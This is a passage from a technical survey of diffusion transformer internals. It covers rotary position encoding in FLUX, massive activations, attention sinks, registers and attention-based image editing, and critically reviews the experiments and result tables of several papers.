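Suppose both arrows have length 1 and point the same way, so α = 0. The query is in column 10, the key is in column 13, and θ = 1. RoPE turns the query by 10 radians and the key by 13, which leaves them 3 radians apart, so the pair contributes cos 3 = −0.99. Moving both tokens 20 columns to the right doesn't change this contribution. In a slow pair with θ = 0.01, the arrows for the same two tokens end up 0.03 radians apart, and the contribution stays at 1.00. The last column of the table shows a slow pair whose arrows started at right angles because the contents don't match.

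| Offset | Fast pair, matching content | Slow pair, matching content | Slow pair, unrelated content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.00 | −0.01 |
| 3 | −0.99 | 1.00 | −0.03 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 1.00 | −0.06 |

The fast pair is very sensitive to distance, while the slow pair responds almost entirely to content. The fast pair returns to its starting angle after 6.3 positions, so the model needs the slower pairs to distinguish a close neighbour from a token seven columns away.

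### Rows, columns and text in FLUX

A position in an image has two coordinates, so FLUX.1 rotates one part of each head's channels by column and another by row, and leaves a third unrotated. At 1024 × 1024 pixels, positions run from (0, 0) to (63, 63).

*Latent Fusion* (Dulani, 2026) reports that FLUX.2 splits each head's 128 channels into four groups of 32, which encode an image index, the row, the column and a layer index. With FLUX.2's rotary base of 2,000, the fastest channel pair in a group completes a turn every 6.3 tokens, pair 4 every 42 and the slowest every 7,814. The slowest pair therefore hardly turns across an image 64 tokens wide.

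FLUX.1 gives every text token position zero, the same as the top-left patch. RoPE therefore provides no information about word order, which has to come from T5. The shared text position also makes the offset between an image token and any text token equal to the image token's own position in the picture, so FLUX can use absolute position even though RoPE encodes only offsets.

### Changing position in one layer

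*FreeFlux* generated 250 images with FLUX.1-dev, using 50 prompts with five random seeds each. It then regenerated each image with RoPE altered in only one of the 57 layers. In that layer, the image queries kept their normal rotation, while the image keys either lost theirs or received the rotation for a shifted position. For example, a shift of (10, 10) gives the keys positions from (10, 10) to (73, 73).

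The measure was PSNR, which compares two images pixel by pixel and is higher when they are more alike. *FreeFlux* interprets a low PSNR as reliance on position and a high one as reliance on content similarity. From the averages, it chose two groups of layers for editing:

| Group | Layers |
|---|---|
| Most dependent on position | 1, 2, 4, 26, 30, 54, 55 |
| More dependent on content | 0, 7, 8, 9, 10, 18, 25, 28, 37, 42, 45, 50, 56 |

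Dependence on position doesn't steadily rise or fall with depth. Layer 0 was the least sensitive to changes to the keys' rotation, which left the images almost identical. Layer 2 was the most sensitive. Removing the rotation there severely damaged the images, and shifting it produced stripes.

*FreeFlux* suggests that layer 2 uses absolute position, because after a shift there is no longer a key at (0, 0) for the query at (0, 0). But relative position would explain the stripes equally well. After a horizontal shift of 20, queries in the leftmost 20 columns have no key at offset zero, and every other query has the key of a patch 20 columns to its left at that offset. Shifting the image queries and keys together would help decide between the explanations, because it would leave all scores between image tokens unchanged and alter only those between image and text.

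### What the probe can't separate

The probe is better evidence for the position group than for the content group. A high PSNR shows that the change to a layer barely affects the image, but this may be because the layer's image tokens attend mostly to text, or because its attention contributes little to the image. Five layers in the content group (0, 18, 25, 28 and 56) are vital blocks, so their blocks clearly do something important. The other eight are not, and they may be in the content group partly because they are not very important.

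Removing the rotation from the keys alone also affects more than position. An unrotated key is the same as a key at position (0, 0), so the change effectively moves every image key to the top-left corner. The queries still rotate according to their own positions, which distorts the comparison of content in the fast pairs. The change would therefore also harm a layer that relied only on content in those pairs. Removing the rotation from both queries and keys would leave a plain comparison of content.

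As with other interventions, some of the damage in layer 2 may come from the unusual input. After a shift, an image token can no longer attend to itself at offset zero, and some offsets exceed the 63 positions that a 1024-pixel image allows.

### Choosing layers for an edit

*FreeFlux* also tested its groups by using them to edit images. It generates a source image and an edited image in parallel from the same noise. In selected layers, the edited image's queries attend to the source image's keys and values. The choice of layers depends on the edit:

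- To add an object, it shares keys and values in the position group, so that each patch takes in what the source had at the same place. This can suppress the new object. *FreeFlux* therefore runs the first few steps, uses the attention map for the object's word to find where the object is forming, and restarts with sharing switched off in that region.
- For a non-rigid change, such as making a standing dog jump, it shares keys and values in the content group. The dog's new legs can then take their fur from the old ones even though they are somewhere else.
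- To replace a background, it copies only the values, only inside a mask of the foreground object, and in all 57 layers. It stops after 45 of the 50 steps.

Swapping the two groups shows how much the choice matters. Both columns in the table are CLIP scores. The first compares the edited image with the source, and the second measures whether the image changed in the direction the text described.

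| Edit | Layers with sharing | Similarity to source | Requested change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an object | Position group | 0.974 | 0.202 |
| | Content group | 0.926 | 0.198 |
| | All | 0.969 | 0.202 |
| Non-rigid change | Content group | 0.940 | 0.153 |
| | Position group | 0.992 | 0.057 |
| | All | 0.996 | 0.008 |

For non-rigid changes, sharing in the seven position layers nearly reproduces the source, while sharing in the 13 content layers lets the dog move. The smaller group copies more, so the number of layers can't explain the difference. When an object is added, the choice of group hardly affects the requested change but does affect how well the rest of the picture is preserved.

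This supports the claim that the position layers carry information from place to place. It is less clear that the content layers match by content, because weak layers would also copy little. The comparison doesn't include a version with no sharing, which would show how much of the dog's appearance comes through these layers.

The 37 participants in a study preferred *FreeFlux* to four other editing methods in 51% of choices for added objects, 74% for non-rigid changes and 81% for backgrounds.

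### Position and content within a layer

Sorting whole layers into two groups is coarse, because every layer has both fast and slow pairs. Mikaeili and colleagues separated the fast pairs from the slow ones in FLUX's single-stream blocks. Attention from a patch stayed close to the patch's own position until they zeroed the fast pairs, and then it spread to regions with similar meaning.

They also tested this when one image attends to another. In the U-Net model SDXL, letting one image attend to another can transfer style between them. In FLUX, a giraffe meant to take the style of a wooden bull came out as a near copy of the bull, because the two images use the same grid of positions. Weakening the fast pairs in the reference image's keys and strengthening the slow ones largely prevented the copying, but weakening the slow pairs instead did not. Removing RoPE from the reference keys altogether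 produced badly damaged images.

The evidence is mostly visual examples, but the contrast between fast and slow pairs is more specific than a general breakdown would be. This contrast also explains how the same layer can match by position in one head or pair and by content in another.

### Images larger than those in training

Generating an image larger than those in its training data disturbs a model's position codes, even without deliberate damage to a layer. At 4096 × 4096 pixels, FLUX has 65,536 image tokens instead of the 4,096 it has at 1024 × 1024, and offsets reach 255 instead of 63. *SEGA* (Rajabi, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) describes how the unfamiliar offsets and the extra tokens spread attention too thinly. The images become blurred, repeat patterns or lose their structure.

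Three standard corrections come from language models. *Position interpolation* divides all angles by the enlargement factor s, which brings every offset back into the trained range. *NTK-aware scaling* raises the base b, which leaves the fastest pair alone and slows the others progressively. *YaRN* treats fast and slow pairs differently and also multiplies all attention scores by a constant, so that the softmax concentrates on fewer tokens. These are the results for FLUX at 4096 × 4096:

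| Correction | ImageReward (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.72 | 183.3 |
| Position interpolation | −0.28 | 208.5 |
| NTK | −0.29 | 182.3 |
| NTK with fixed scaling of scores | 0.66 | 162.9 |
| YaRN | 0.88 | 160.5 |
| SEGA | 1.26 | 150.1 |

Position interpolation is the most informative failure because it shows that keeping offsets within the trained range is not enough. At 2048 × 4096, it did much worse than no correction, with ImageReward falling from 0.39 to −0.83 and FID rising from 159 to 236. With s = 4, neighbouring tokens differ by only 0.25 radians in the fastest pair instead of 1. For matching content, that pair's contribution rises from 0.54 to 0.97, so it barely distinguishes the neighbours. *LooseRoPE* (2026), an editing method, shrinks positions on purpose to make attention less local.

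SEGA builds on a stronger form of NTK and scales each pair separately. It multiplies pair d of the rotated queries and keys by

m_d = m_ref · (1 − σ · s_d)

Here m_ref depends only on the enlargement. To get s_d, SEGA computes the spatial frequencies in the unfinished image and measures the variation at the pair's wavelength, which is the number of tokens per full turn. Above-average variation makes s_d positive and weakens the scaling, while below-average variation strengthens it. The factor σ is close to 0 when the image is mostly noise and rises towards 1 as structure appears.

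Rajabi and colleagues argue that slow pairs support layout and fast pairs support texture. In their example, scaling only the slow pairs, only the fast pairs, or all pairs equally produced different faults. The ablation gives weaker support for scaling pairs separately. A version of SEGA that adjusted scaling only globally, without matching each pair to its own wavelength, reached an FID of 153.6 and achieved nearly three quarters of the improvement over fixed scaling.

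Unfamiliar offsets also do less harm when the network can get the layout from a source other than RoPE. Dulani trained a FLUX.2 editor that receives the source photograph inside each input token, then doubled the width and height of its images. Turning RoPE off ruined the result, but NTK scaling and sharper attention barely changed it.

### Position from other layers

An image token can also carry information about its position that the current layer didn't supply. Earlier layers may have written position into its residual stream, and later layers apply RoPE again. Once the image has taken shape, its content also indicates position, since sky is usually near the top. A layer can therefore look insensitive to position in *FreeFlux*'s probe because the other 56 layers compensate for the change.

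The most direct evidence for such recovery comes from image classifiers, not generators. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) switched off the rotations in the first six of 12 blocks in four RoPE models and left them on in the last six. By the last block, the models had recovered 50% to 71% of the lost spatial structure, measured by whether nearby patches have similar hidden states. The team shuffled the patches first, so the similarity couldn't come from the picture.

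About 20 features in the residual stream held most of this structure in four classifiers that, like Stable Diffusion 3, add position once at the input. When Mannes and colleagues removed those features early in the network, the structure didn't return. If generators behave the same way, altering one layer of FLUX will understate how much the model depends on position, and the residual stream is the place to intervene in Stable Diffusion 3.

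## Massive activations and attention sinks (from 2025)

In a diffusion transformer's residual stream, one or two channels can hold values hundreds of times larger than the typical channel's. Researchers call these values *massive activations*. Separately, a few tokens act as *attention sinks*, drawing far more attention than the others, as the end-of-turn marker does in Qwen-Image. In language models, the first token and punctuation-like tokens hold extreme values and also act as attention sinks. In image classifiers, extreme values appear in a few background patches, which the network uses to store information about the whole image.

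In diffusion transformers, massive activations occupy the same channels in every image token, so no single patch stands out. Attention sinks are particular positions in the sequence, often text tokens. Evidence about massive activations therefore doesn't necessarily apply to attention sinks.

### The same channels in every patch

In *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations*, Gan, Tu and colleagues (2025) counted a value as massive if it was about 100 times the median magnitude in its layer. By that standard, Stable Diffusion 3.5 has one massive channel (676), FLUX has two (154 and 1446), and the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 2.1 has none. The massive channels were the same from image to image. The table gives each channel's average over the patches, and ± shows how much the value varies between patches.

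| Model | Largest channel | Second largest | Tenth largest | Median magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | −44.5 ± 0.5 | 2.0 ± 1.4 | −0.2 ± 2.4 | 0.21 |
| FLUX | 40.7 ± 4.0 | −31.6 ± 8.5 | −0.4 ± 3.2 | 0.13 |

Gan and colleagues conclude that massive channels hold little local information, because they vary little relative to their average. The numbers support this for Stable Diffusion 3.5, but in FLUX both massive channels vary more between patches than the tenth channel does. These channels could distinguish patches well once their large average is subtracted.

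AdaLN's gate is also largest in the massive channels. This could explain why the same channels are massive in every patch, since a block applies one gate to all image tokens. The gate can't be the whole explanation, because a large average also requires the layer's output in that channel to keep the same sign from patch to patch.

### Matching points between images

Massive channels cause trouble when researchers use a generator's features to match points between photographs, such as the left ear of two different cats. The usual method compares patches by cosine similarity. Suppose two patches both have −44.5 in the massive channel, and their remaining channels have length 15 and point in unrelated directions. Their similarity is then

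44.5² / (44.5² + 15²) = 0.90

so two patches with nothing else in common look almost identical.

The remedy, called DiTF, passes the features through the AdaLN step that the model applies next, then zeroes any channels that are still unusually large. On the matching benchmark SPair-71k, this placed 67.1% of points close enough to the right position with FLUX and 64.6% with Stable Diffusion 3.5. U-Net features scored 57.7% and DINOv2 55.6%.

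*Awakening Diffusion Transformers*, a later paper from the same group, reports that diffusion transformer features scored 29.9% without this step and 64.4% with it, under slightly different scoring from the earlier paper. The model's layers take only the normalized residual stream as input, so the low score for raw features reflects how researchers extracted them rather than a weakness in the model.

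That paper also revises the view that massive channels are useless for telling patches apart, because they contain a little spatial information that the normalized features lack. Rescaling these channels and adding them back as extra features raised the matching score from 64.4% to 64.7% and a segmentation score on ADE20K from 55.5 to 56.1. It also reduced the error in estimating depth from 0.231 to 0.220.

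### Zeroing the massive channels in one layer

*Massive Activations Are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested what the channels do during generation by setting them to zero after a single layer of Stable Diffusion 3 and letting the remaining blocks run normally. The images kept their objects, colours and layout but lost texture and small features such as eyes and hair.

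They then scored each altered image against the original. If the change made no difference, the altered image would win about half the time. It won 46% of comparisons on BLIPScore and 51% on CLIPScore, which both measure how well an image matches the prompt, but only 3% on HPSv2.1 and 8% on an aesthetic score. The paper uses the last two as measures of local detail, but they respond to visual quality in general, so the images themselves are better evidence that the loss is in fine detail.

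The same paper compared 1,000 prompts and found that the massive value in Stable Diffusion 3 stayed near 150 regardless of the prompt, but rose steadily as the image became less noisy. The prompt had little effect even though the gate that seems to produce the value depends on both the timestep and the pooled text embedding. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (July 2026) reports the same pattern and extends it to the class-conditional DiT. Both papers take this as support for the link between massive values and detail, because detail forms late in sampling, when the values are largest.

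In that paper's control, zeroing the same number of randomly chosen ordinary channels had almost no visible effect, so the damage is specific to the massive ones. But the damage may come from layer norm rather than from anything those channels represent, because a massive channel dominates the standard deviation by which layer norm divides each token. In a vector of 1,500 channels, with one at 150 and the others varying by about 1, the standard deviation is about 4. Zeroing the massive channel would reduce it to about 1, so every other channel would enter the next layer four times too large.

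Random channels don't control for this, because each contributes almost nothing to the standard deviation. Replacing the massive channel with its average over the image would be a more informative test, because it would keep the scale and remove only the differences between patches.

### Guidance away from the damaged version

At each step, *Detail Guidance* pushes the normal prediction away from the one made with the massive channels suppressed, just as *Seg4Diff* did with blurred attention.

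These are the results from *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Higher is better for every measure.

| Sampling | CLIP score | BLIPScore | HPSv2.1 | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 24.90 | 70.09 | 23.65 | 5.94 |
| Detail Guidance | 26.01 | 83.66 | 29.23 | 6.16 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 27.67 | 92.62 | 29.9 | 6.01 |
| Both | 27.68 | 91.61 | 30.7 | 6.18 |

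Detail Guidance improves image quality when added to classifier-free guidance and leaves the match with the prompt about the same, as expected if the channels control detail. It also raises BLIPScore, a measure of prompt match, by more than 13 points when used alone. This gain would be surprising if the channels affected only texture, but unguided images are often poorly formed, and a more recognizable object also matches its name better.

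The choice of channels matters here too. In Stable Diffusion 3 without other guidance, suppressing the massive channels raised HPSv2.1 from 21.84 to 28.65, while suppressing random channels raised it only to 23.42. Part of the larger gain comes from a schedule that leaves the massive channels almost intact early in sampling and removes them late. With constant suppression, the score was 27.16. The schedule is meant to preserve global structure in the early steps, which implies that the massive channels contribute to more than detail at that stage.

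### Copying channels from one image to another

Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (May 2026) go further in *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, describing massive activations as the main carriers of semantic information. They studied FLUX.1-schnell, FLUX.1-dev, FLUX.2-klein, Qwen-Image and SANA1.5. For each image and layer, they ranked the channels by the size of their average activation and took the top k, without setting a threshold for "massive".

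In the first experiment, they zeroed the top k channels in every layer at every step. Prompt matching and image quality collapsed, while zeroing the k lowest-ranked channels had little effect. Zeroing channels in the text tokens hurt prompt matching about as much as zeroing them in the image tokens, but it left the images looking more natural.

The second experiment tested whether the channels follow the shape of objects. It used the 12 top channels of the image tokens at the last step to sort the patches into two clusters, then compared the clusters with a segmentation model's outline of the main object. In FLUX.2-klein, the overlap (mIoU) peaked at about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 for the lowest-ranked channels, and random channels fell in between. A score of 0.5 is modest because mIoU averages the overlap for the object and the background. If the object covers 30% of the image, a mask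 that marks everything as background scores 0.35.

The third experiment tests most directly whether the top channels carry meaning. They generated a source and a target image from the same noise with different prompts. In the middle third of the blocks, they overwrote the target's top channels with the source's, but only in patches belonging to the source's main object. They scored each result by multiplying its similarity to the source by its similarity to the target, so a high score requires elements of both. The table compares 1,024 top channels with equal numbers of random and lowest-ranked ones. "Text" scores use CLIP to compare the result with the two prompts, and "image" scores use DINOv2 to compare it with the source and target images.

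| Model | Text: top | Text: random | Text: lowest | Image: top | Image: random | Image: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | 44.1 | 39.0 | 42.3 | 20.1 | 14.8 | 18.6 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 42.5 | 40.9 | 38.8 | 19.2 | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 41.7 | 40.9 | 41.2 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.2 |
| Qwen-Image | 44.5 | 32.8 | 31.5 | 18.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| SANA1.5 | 41.0 | 40.2 | 40.2 | 15.7 | 16.0 | 15.7 |

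In Qwen-Image, the top channels clearly matter, since copying the others leaves the target almost unchanged. In FLUX.2-klein and SANA1.5, any 1,024 channels work about equally well. The paper overstates these results by describing the advantage of the top channels as consistent across all five models.

The number of channels copied also weakens the link to massive activations. The experiment copied a third of FLUX.1's 3,072 channels, while Gan and colleagues found only two that were massive. Copying so much of the residual stream in many blocks at every step is a large intervention. Without the mask, it made FLUX.1-dev's target nearly identical to the source (DINOv2 similarity 99.9). Averaging all channels of the two runs in the same blocks had a similar effect in FLUX.1-schnell (99.7), so repeated overwriting evidently pulls the image towards the source even when it doesn't target particular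 channels.

Turri and colleagues also placed the subject of a reference photograph in a new scene by copying channels from the photograph's reconstruction. In FLUX.1-dev, this gave a similarity to the reconstructed subject of 85.9, compared with 67.0 for TokenVerse, a method that works through the text tokens. But the match with the prompt was lower, at 75.3 compared with 82.5.

### Detail or meaning?

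The two papers reach opposite conclusions partly because their interventions differ. Detail Guidance zeroed one or a few channels after a single layer, so later blocks could rebuild the missing information or rely on other channels. Turri and colleagues changed many more channels in every layer, so the network could not recover. Both papers can be right about their own results, since an object's identity can survive the first change but not the second.

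The finding that massive activations follow the shape of objects is also compatible with the finding that the prompt hardly affects their size. Suppose a channel has a value of 45 on a dog and 38 on the grass around it, in equal numbers of patches, so its average is 41.5. If another prompt produces a boat on water with the same two values in equal numbers of patches, the average stays the same, but the pattern outlines the boat. The timestep can set the average while the image determines the small differences around it.

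The disagreement is over whether the one or two extreme channels carry the prompt's meaning. The transplant doesn't answer this, because it also moved hundreds of ordinary channels. Copying only channels 154 and 1446 between two FLUX images would test it directly. For now, the evidence favours the narrower claim that these channels are necessary for normal image quality and loosely follow the layout. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the single extreme channel has nearly the same value in every patch, so it can convey little about what the patches depict.

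### Suppressing the most attended tokens

A common explanation for attention sinks is that a head must assign all its attention weight even when no token is useful, and a token with a small value vector adds little to the head's output. In language models, removing the sinks can destabilize generation. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (Wu and Summa, 2026) tests whether removing them has the same effect in Stable Diffusion 3.

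They measured the average attention that each key j receives from all N queries:

m_j = (1/N) · Σ_i A_ij

The sinks are the k keys with the highest m_j, chosen separately for each head, layer and step. On average, the top key received 1.9% of a head's attention in layer 6, 9.5% in layer 12 (about 400 times an equal share) and 5.1% in layer 18. Of 48,000 recorded sinks, all but one were text tokens. The first token in the sequence, the usual sink in language models, was almost never a sink here.

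To remove a sink, they subtracted 10,000 from its attention score before the softmax, which reduces its weight to practically zero. They generated images for the 553 GenEval prompts with and without the sink, using the same seeds. They treated a difference in CLIP score below 0.002 as negligible. LPIPS measures how different the image without the sink looks from the original.

| Sinks removed per head | Change in CLIP score | Change in HPSv2 | LPIPS from the original |
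|---|---|---|---|
| One, in layer 12 | −0.0005 | +0.0003 | 0.19 |
| One, in layers 6, 12 and 18 | +0.0009 | +0.0001 | 0.24 |
| Five, in layer 12 | +0.0011 | −0.0020 | 0.31 |

The images changed in all three cases but still matched the prompt. To test whether removing any token would change them as much, Wu and Summa removed the same sink keys from every head in layer 12 and compared the results with removing random keys. Removing one sink gave an LPIPS of 0.35, compared with 0.05 for one random token. Removing ten or more sinks also lowered HPSv2 more than removing random tokens did, while the CLIP score stayed steady.

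The result also holds without joint attention. In the middle of SDXL's U-Net, removing sinks from either self-attention or cross-attention left the CLIP score unchanged and altered the images less (LPIPS 0.05 and 0.08).

Wu and Summa interpret the drift as movement among images the model could equally well have produced, but their own calibration suggests a larger disturbance. The distance between the two sets of images was 432 for the mildest intervention and nearly 1,000 for the others, compared with 115 for a new seed and 331 for a different sampling schedule.

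The finding that alignment survives also depends on what they measured. They used GenEval's prompts but not its object detector, which would have checked counts and positions. CLIP scores measure both poorly. Tests with a model that answers questions about images showed no loss either, which supports the finding, but small counting errors could still have gone unnoticed. They also removed sinks from at most three layers at a time, so the other layers could still use theirs.

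### Sinks in FLUX and in an autoregressive generator

The location of attention sinks depends on the model. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two diffusion transformers, FLUX.1-dev and Z-Image, with Infinity-2B. Infinity-2B is *autoregressive*, meaning it generates an image in order from coarse to fine, and each token can attend only to what came before.

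In Infinity-2B, the first token was the strongest sink in 38% of heads and among the top five in all of them. In both diffusion models, the first token was the strongest sink in fewer than 1% of heads. FLUX instead favoured three other positions:

| Position in FLUX's sequence | Strongest sink | Among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Text token 7 | 13% of heads | 32% |
| Text token 511, the last before the image | 6% | 23% |
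| The image's bottom-left patch | 3% | 18% |

With a short prompt, the last text token is padding. The corner patch is always in the same position, but its content varies. Both facts are consistent with sinks being convenient places to put unneeded attention, rather than tokens the model attends to for their meaning.

In FLUX, image tokens made up 41% of sinks early in sampling and 50% late, whereas nearly all sinks in Stable Diffusion 3 were text tokens. The strongest sink was usually stable from one step to the next (79% overlap), but less so over a whole stage of sampling (61%). So "dynamic" sinks mostly move among a few preferred positions.

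Only 3% to 5% of heads concentrated their attention strongly on one token. Li and colleagues found that disturbing these heads changed generation more than disturbing other heads, while disturbing the sink positions in the diffusion models often had limited effects. A head that attends to a sink in some patches may do useful work in others, and removing the head removes both, so a head may be needed even if the sink it attends to is not.

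### Adding registers in pixel space

Starodubcev, Sudakov and colleagues (2026), in *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, found that giving a model extra places to put attention helps it, at least when those places exist during training. This would be unexpected if sinks were unnecessary. The team trained class-conditional models directly on pixels, with no autoencoder, and added 32 learned registers to the sequence of patches.

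Vision classifiers need registers because some background patches become outliers, with vectors much longer than the rest. The pixel-space models had no such patches. This is consistent with the work on massive channels, because a channel that is extreme in every patch doesn't make any one patch an outlier. Yet the models trained with registers produced better images, and some of their registers became outliers. The table gives FID, where lower is better.

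| Model works on | Smaller model, without registers | With registers | Larger model, without registers | With registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 7.39 | 5.30 | 3.52 | 2.69 |
| Ordinary latents | 10.40 | 9.40 | 2.53 | 2.38 |
| DINOv2 features | 6.58 | 7.48 | 3.91 | 4.44 |

Registers help most when the model generates pixels, help a little when it generates the kind of latents that Stable Diffusion and FLUX use, and hurt when it generates DINOv2 features. Starodubcev and colleagues suggest that patch tokens in pixel space have to carry both fine noise and global information, and that registers take over some of this load. Registers made the patch features smoother, mainly at high noise levels, which supports this explanation.

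The registers seemed to serve different functions. When the team trained probes to predict the image's class from individual registers, accuracy ranged from about 2% to 90%. The registers with the longest vectors gave the lowest accuracy, so they seem to act only as sinks. Others attended to distinct regions, such as a bird or the jungle behind it, and evidently stored content. Part of the high accuracy may come from the class label, as with other probes of class-conditional models.

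The benefit depended on where the registers entered. In a 12-block model trained for 120 epochs, adding registers from the fifth block on lowered FID from 11.1 to 6.5, while adding them in all blocks raised it to 11.9. Registers that enter too early may fill with uninformative content before the patches contain anything worth storing.

Some existing designs may have benefited from registers by accident. JiT, another pixel-space model, adds copies of the class label to the image sequence. In a matched comparison at the smaller size, this lowered FID from 7.39 to 4.71, and blank registers alone achieved nearly four fifths of that reduction. The team also found a few text tokens with unusually long vectors in large text-to-image models. These may serve the same function as padding and template tokens in FLUX and Qwen-Image.

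### Removing sinks during training

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TSGate*, studied sinks in image generators trained on captions with a fixed structure of headings. Many developers now train on such captions, but users write plain sentences. In the models they examined, heading markers and separators received more than 20 times the attention of an average token. When a plain prompt left these markers out, image tokens attended less to the text in the early steps, and the images had missing objects or muddled layouts.

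*Gated attention*, a technique from language models, gives a head another way to contribute nothing. It multiplies the attention output A by a gate between 0 and 1 before the output matrix. The standard gate depends only on a score C that each token computes from its own vector. TSGate adds a learned bias B that depends on the timestep:

Y = (A ⊙ σ(C + B(t))) · W

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If C is −2, the standard gate lets through 12% of a channel. Adding a bias of 2 at an early step would raise this to 50%. The bias is useful because image tokens at early steps are mostly noise, which makes them a poor basis for deciding how much to let through.

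The team trained three models from scratch on 100 million images because adding gates halfway through training had given worse results than using no gates. They evaluated the models on DPG-Bench, which uses detailed prompts, giving the prompts both as plain text and rewritten in the training format.

| Model | DPG, plain | DPG, rewritten | GenEval | T2I-CompBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 55.5 | 78.6 | 0.786 | 0.522 |
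| Standard gate | 59.0 | 78.3 | 0.786 | 0.516 |
| TSGate | 60.7 | 79.4 | 0.806 | 0.524 |

The standard gate suppressed the sinks and recovered 3.5 of the 23 points that the model lost on plain prompts. TSGate recovered 5.3. Sinks are therefore at most a small part of the problem with unfamiliar prompts, and the team argues that removing them isn't enough. Weak early attention to the text may be another part, but the evidence for that is only correlational. The model with the standard gate also had fewer parameters (1.16 billion, compared with 1.25 billion for the other two), which could partly explain why it recovered less than TSGate.

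### Unnecessary at inference

Wu and Summa limit their claim to the trained model. They show that after removing attention to its strongest sinks in a few layers, its images still match the prompt about as well. The model does use that attention, since removing it changes the image far more than removing attention to a random token. The change may not matter to someone who wants any good picture of a dog, but it matters for editing, where the rest of the picture should stay the same, and for sparse attention methods that are supposed to reproduce the full model's output.

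Whether a trained model works without a component also depends on whether the component was ever removed during training. Starodubcev and colleagues built a guidance method that compares predictions with and without registers. Its FID was 13.13 when the model had always been trained with registers, but 3.46 when training dropped them in 3% of cases. A model may therefore fail after a component is removed simply because it was never trained without it, and success after removal doesn't show that the component was useless during training.

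The gated models are the closest thing to a test of the role of sinks in training. The model with the standard gate had much weaker sinks from the start of training and still matched the ungated model on GenEval and on prompts in the training format. Sinks therefore seem dispensable even in training, provided that the heads have another way to contribute nothing.

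## U-Net attention editing moved to joint attention (from 2024)

Prompt-to-Prompt can turn a panda into a dragon in a U-Net by generating both images from the same noise and using the panda run's cross-attention maps in the dragon run. The attention weights come from the old prompt and the values from the new one, so the dragon appears where the panda was. Edits like this were some of the best evidence that attention controls composition in U-Nets. But *QK-Edit* (2026), an editing method for FLUX and the video model HunyuanVideo, shows that applying U-Net attention edits directly to FLUX gives poor results.

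### Why a direct copy fails

One reason is that text and image tokens share a softmax. Suppose an image token gives text 60% of its weight in the panda run and 30% in the dragon run. Copying only the image-reads-text weights from the panda run into the dragon run makes the token's weights add up to 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3, so its attention output is on the wrong scale. Copying the scores before the softmax keeps the total at 1, but also changes how much weight is left for the image. In a U-Net, cross-attention and self-attention have separate softmaxes, so changing one doesn't change the other's weights.

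Copying the whole attention matrix keeps each row's total at 1 but mismatches the text tokens and their weights. *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (Shin, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the panda prompt's text-to-text attention weights are then applied to the dragon prompt's text values. T5 splits "panda" into three tokens but keeps "dragon" as one, so every later word moves two positions earlier and receives weights computed for a different word. Prompt-to-Prompt needs an explicit mapping between the two prompts' tokens, which is hard to define when the new prompt describes a very different scene, such as a princess on an elephant.

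Network depth makes this worse because a mismatch in one MM-DiT block enters the text tokens' residual stream, and later blocks compute from it. In a U-Net, a mismatch in one layer doesn't change the text that the next layer receives.

### What the four parts look like

Shin and colleagues examined the four parts of the attention matrix in several versions of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 and in FLUX.1. Image-to-image attention follows spatial layout and geometry, much like self-attention in a U-Net. Text-to-text attention is close to an identity matrix because each token attends mostly to itself, but it also shows strong signals at special tokens such as the end-of-text marker.

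Attention from image patches to text tokens and attention in the other direction can both locate a word in the image, but the first gives clearer maps in most blocks. Shin and colleagues attribute this to patches competing for a text token's attention. The token has to divide its weight among thousands of patches, so each patch of a large object gets little, whereas every patch of a panda can give the word "panda" a high weight at the same time.

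They then copied parts of the matrix from a run about a dancing bear into a run with an empty prompt. Copying only the image-reads-image part preserved the bear's layout and geometry. Copying the text-reads-text part had the least effect, and copying the whole matrix gave the closest match to the original picture. The U-Net finding that self-attention governs spatial structure seems to hold in joint attention. The experiment gives less support to the idea that word maps control the layout, because the image-reads-image part preserves it without them.

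### Noisy maps and the choice of blocks

Larger models located words correctly but gave noisier maps. Shin and colleagues compare this to large image classifiers, where adding registers removes similar noise. Retraining an MM-DiT with registers was too expensive, so they didn't test whether the cause is the same. The cause may be different because, unlike those in classifiers, the extreme values in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX aren't limited to particular patches.

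To find the cleanest blocks, they generated images for 100 prompts and used Grounded SAM2, a separate segmentation system, to outline the objects. They ranked each block by how well its image-reads-text maps matched the outlines on three measures. The table lists the five best blocks in each model, best first, before and after smoothing the maps with a Gaussian blur.

| Model | Without smoothing | With smoothing |
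|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 7, 8, 5, 4, 9 | 7, 8, 5, 4, 9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 7, 8, 5, 9, 6 | 7, 9, 8, 5, 10 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 18, 16, 29, 21, 14 | 18, 21, 20, 24, 16 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 11, 50, 18, 13, 10 | 18, 17, 12, 14, 11 |

Smoothing changes the ranking mainly in the two larger models, so some of their noisy blocks must contain useful maps. The very early and late blocks were noisy in every model. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the list includes blocks 7 to 9, which are also vital blocks. In FLUX, single-stream block 50 ranks second before smoothing, but the top five blocks after smoothing are all late double-stream blocks. This is some evidence that FLUX's single-stream blocks link words to regions less clearly.

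### Replacing image queries and keys

Shin and colleagues edit images by replacing the new picture's image queries and keys with those of the source picture. The text queries and keys, and all values, still come from the new run. The model then computes the softmax as usual, so the weights sum to 1. Each part of the matrix now combines the two runs as follows:

| Part | Queries from | Keys from |
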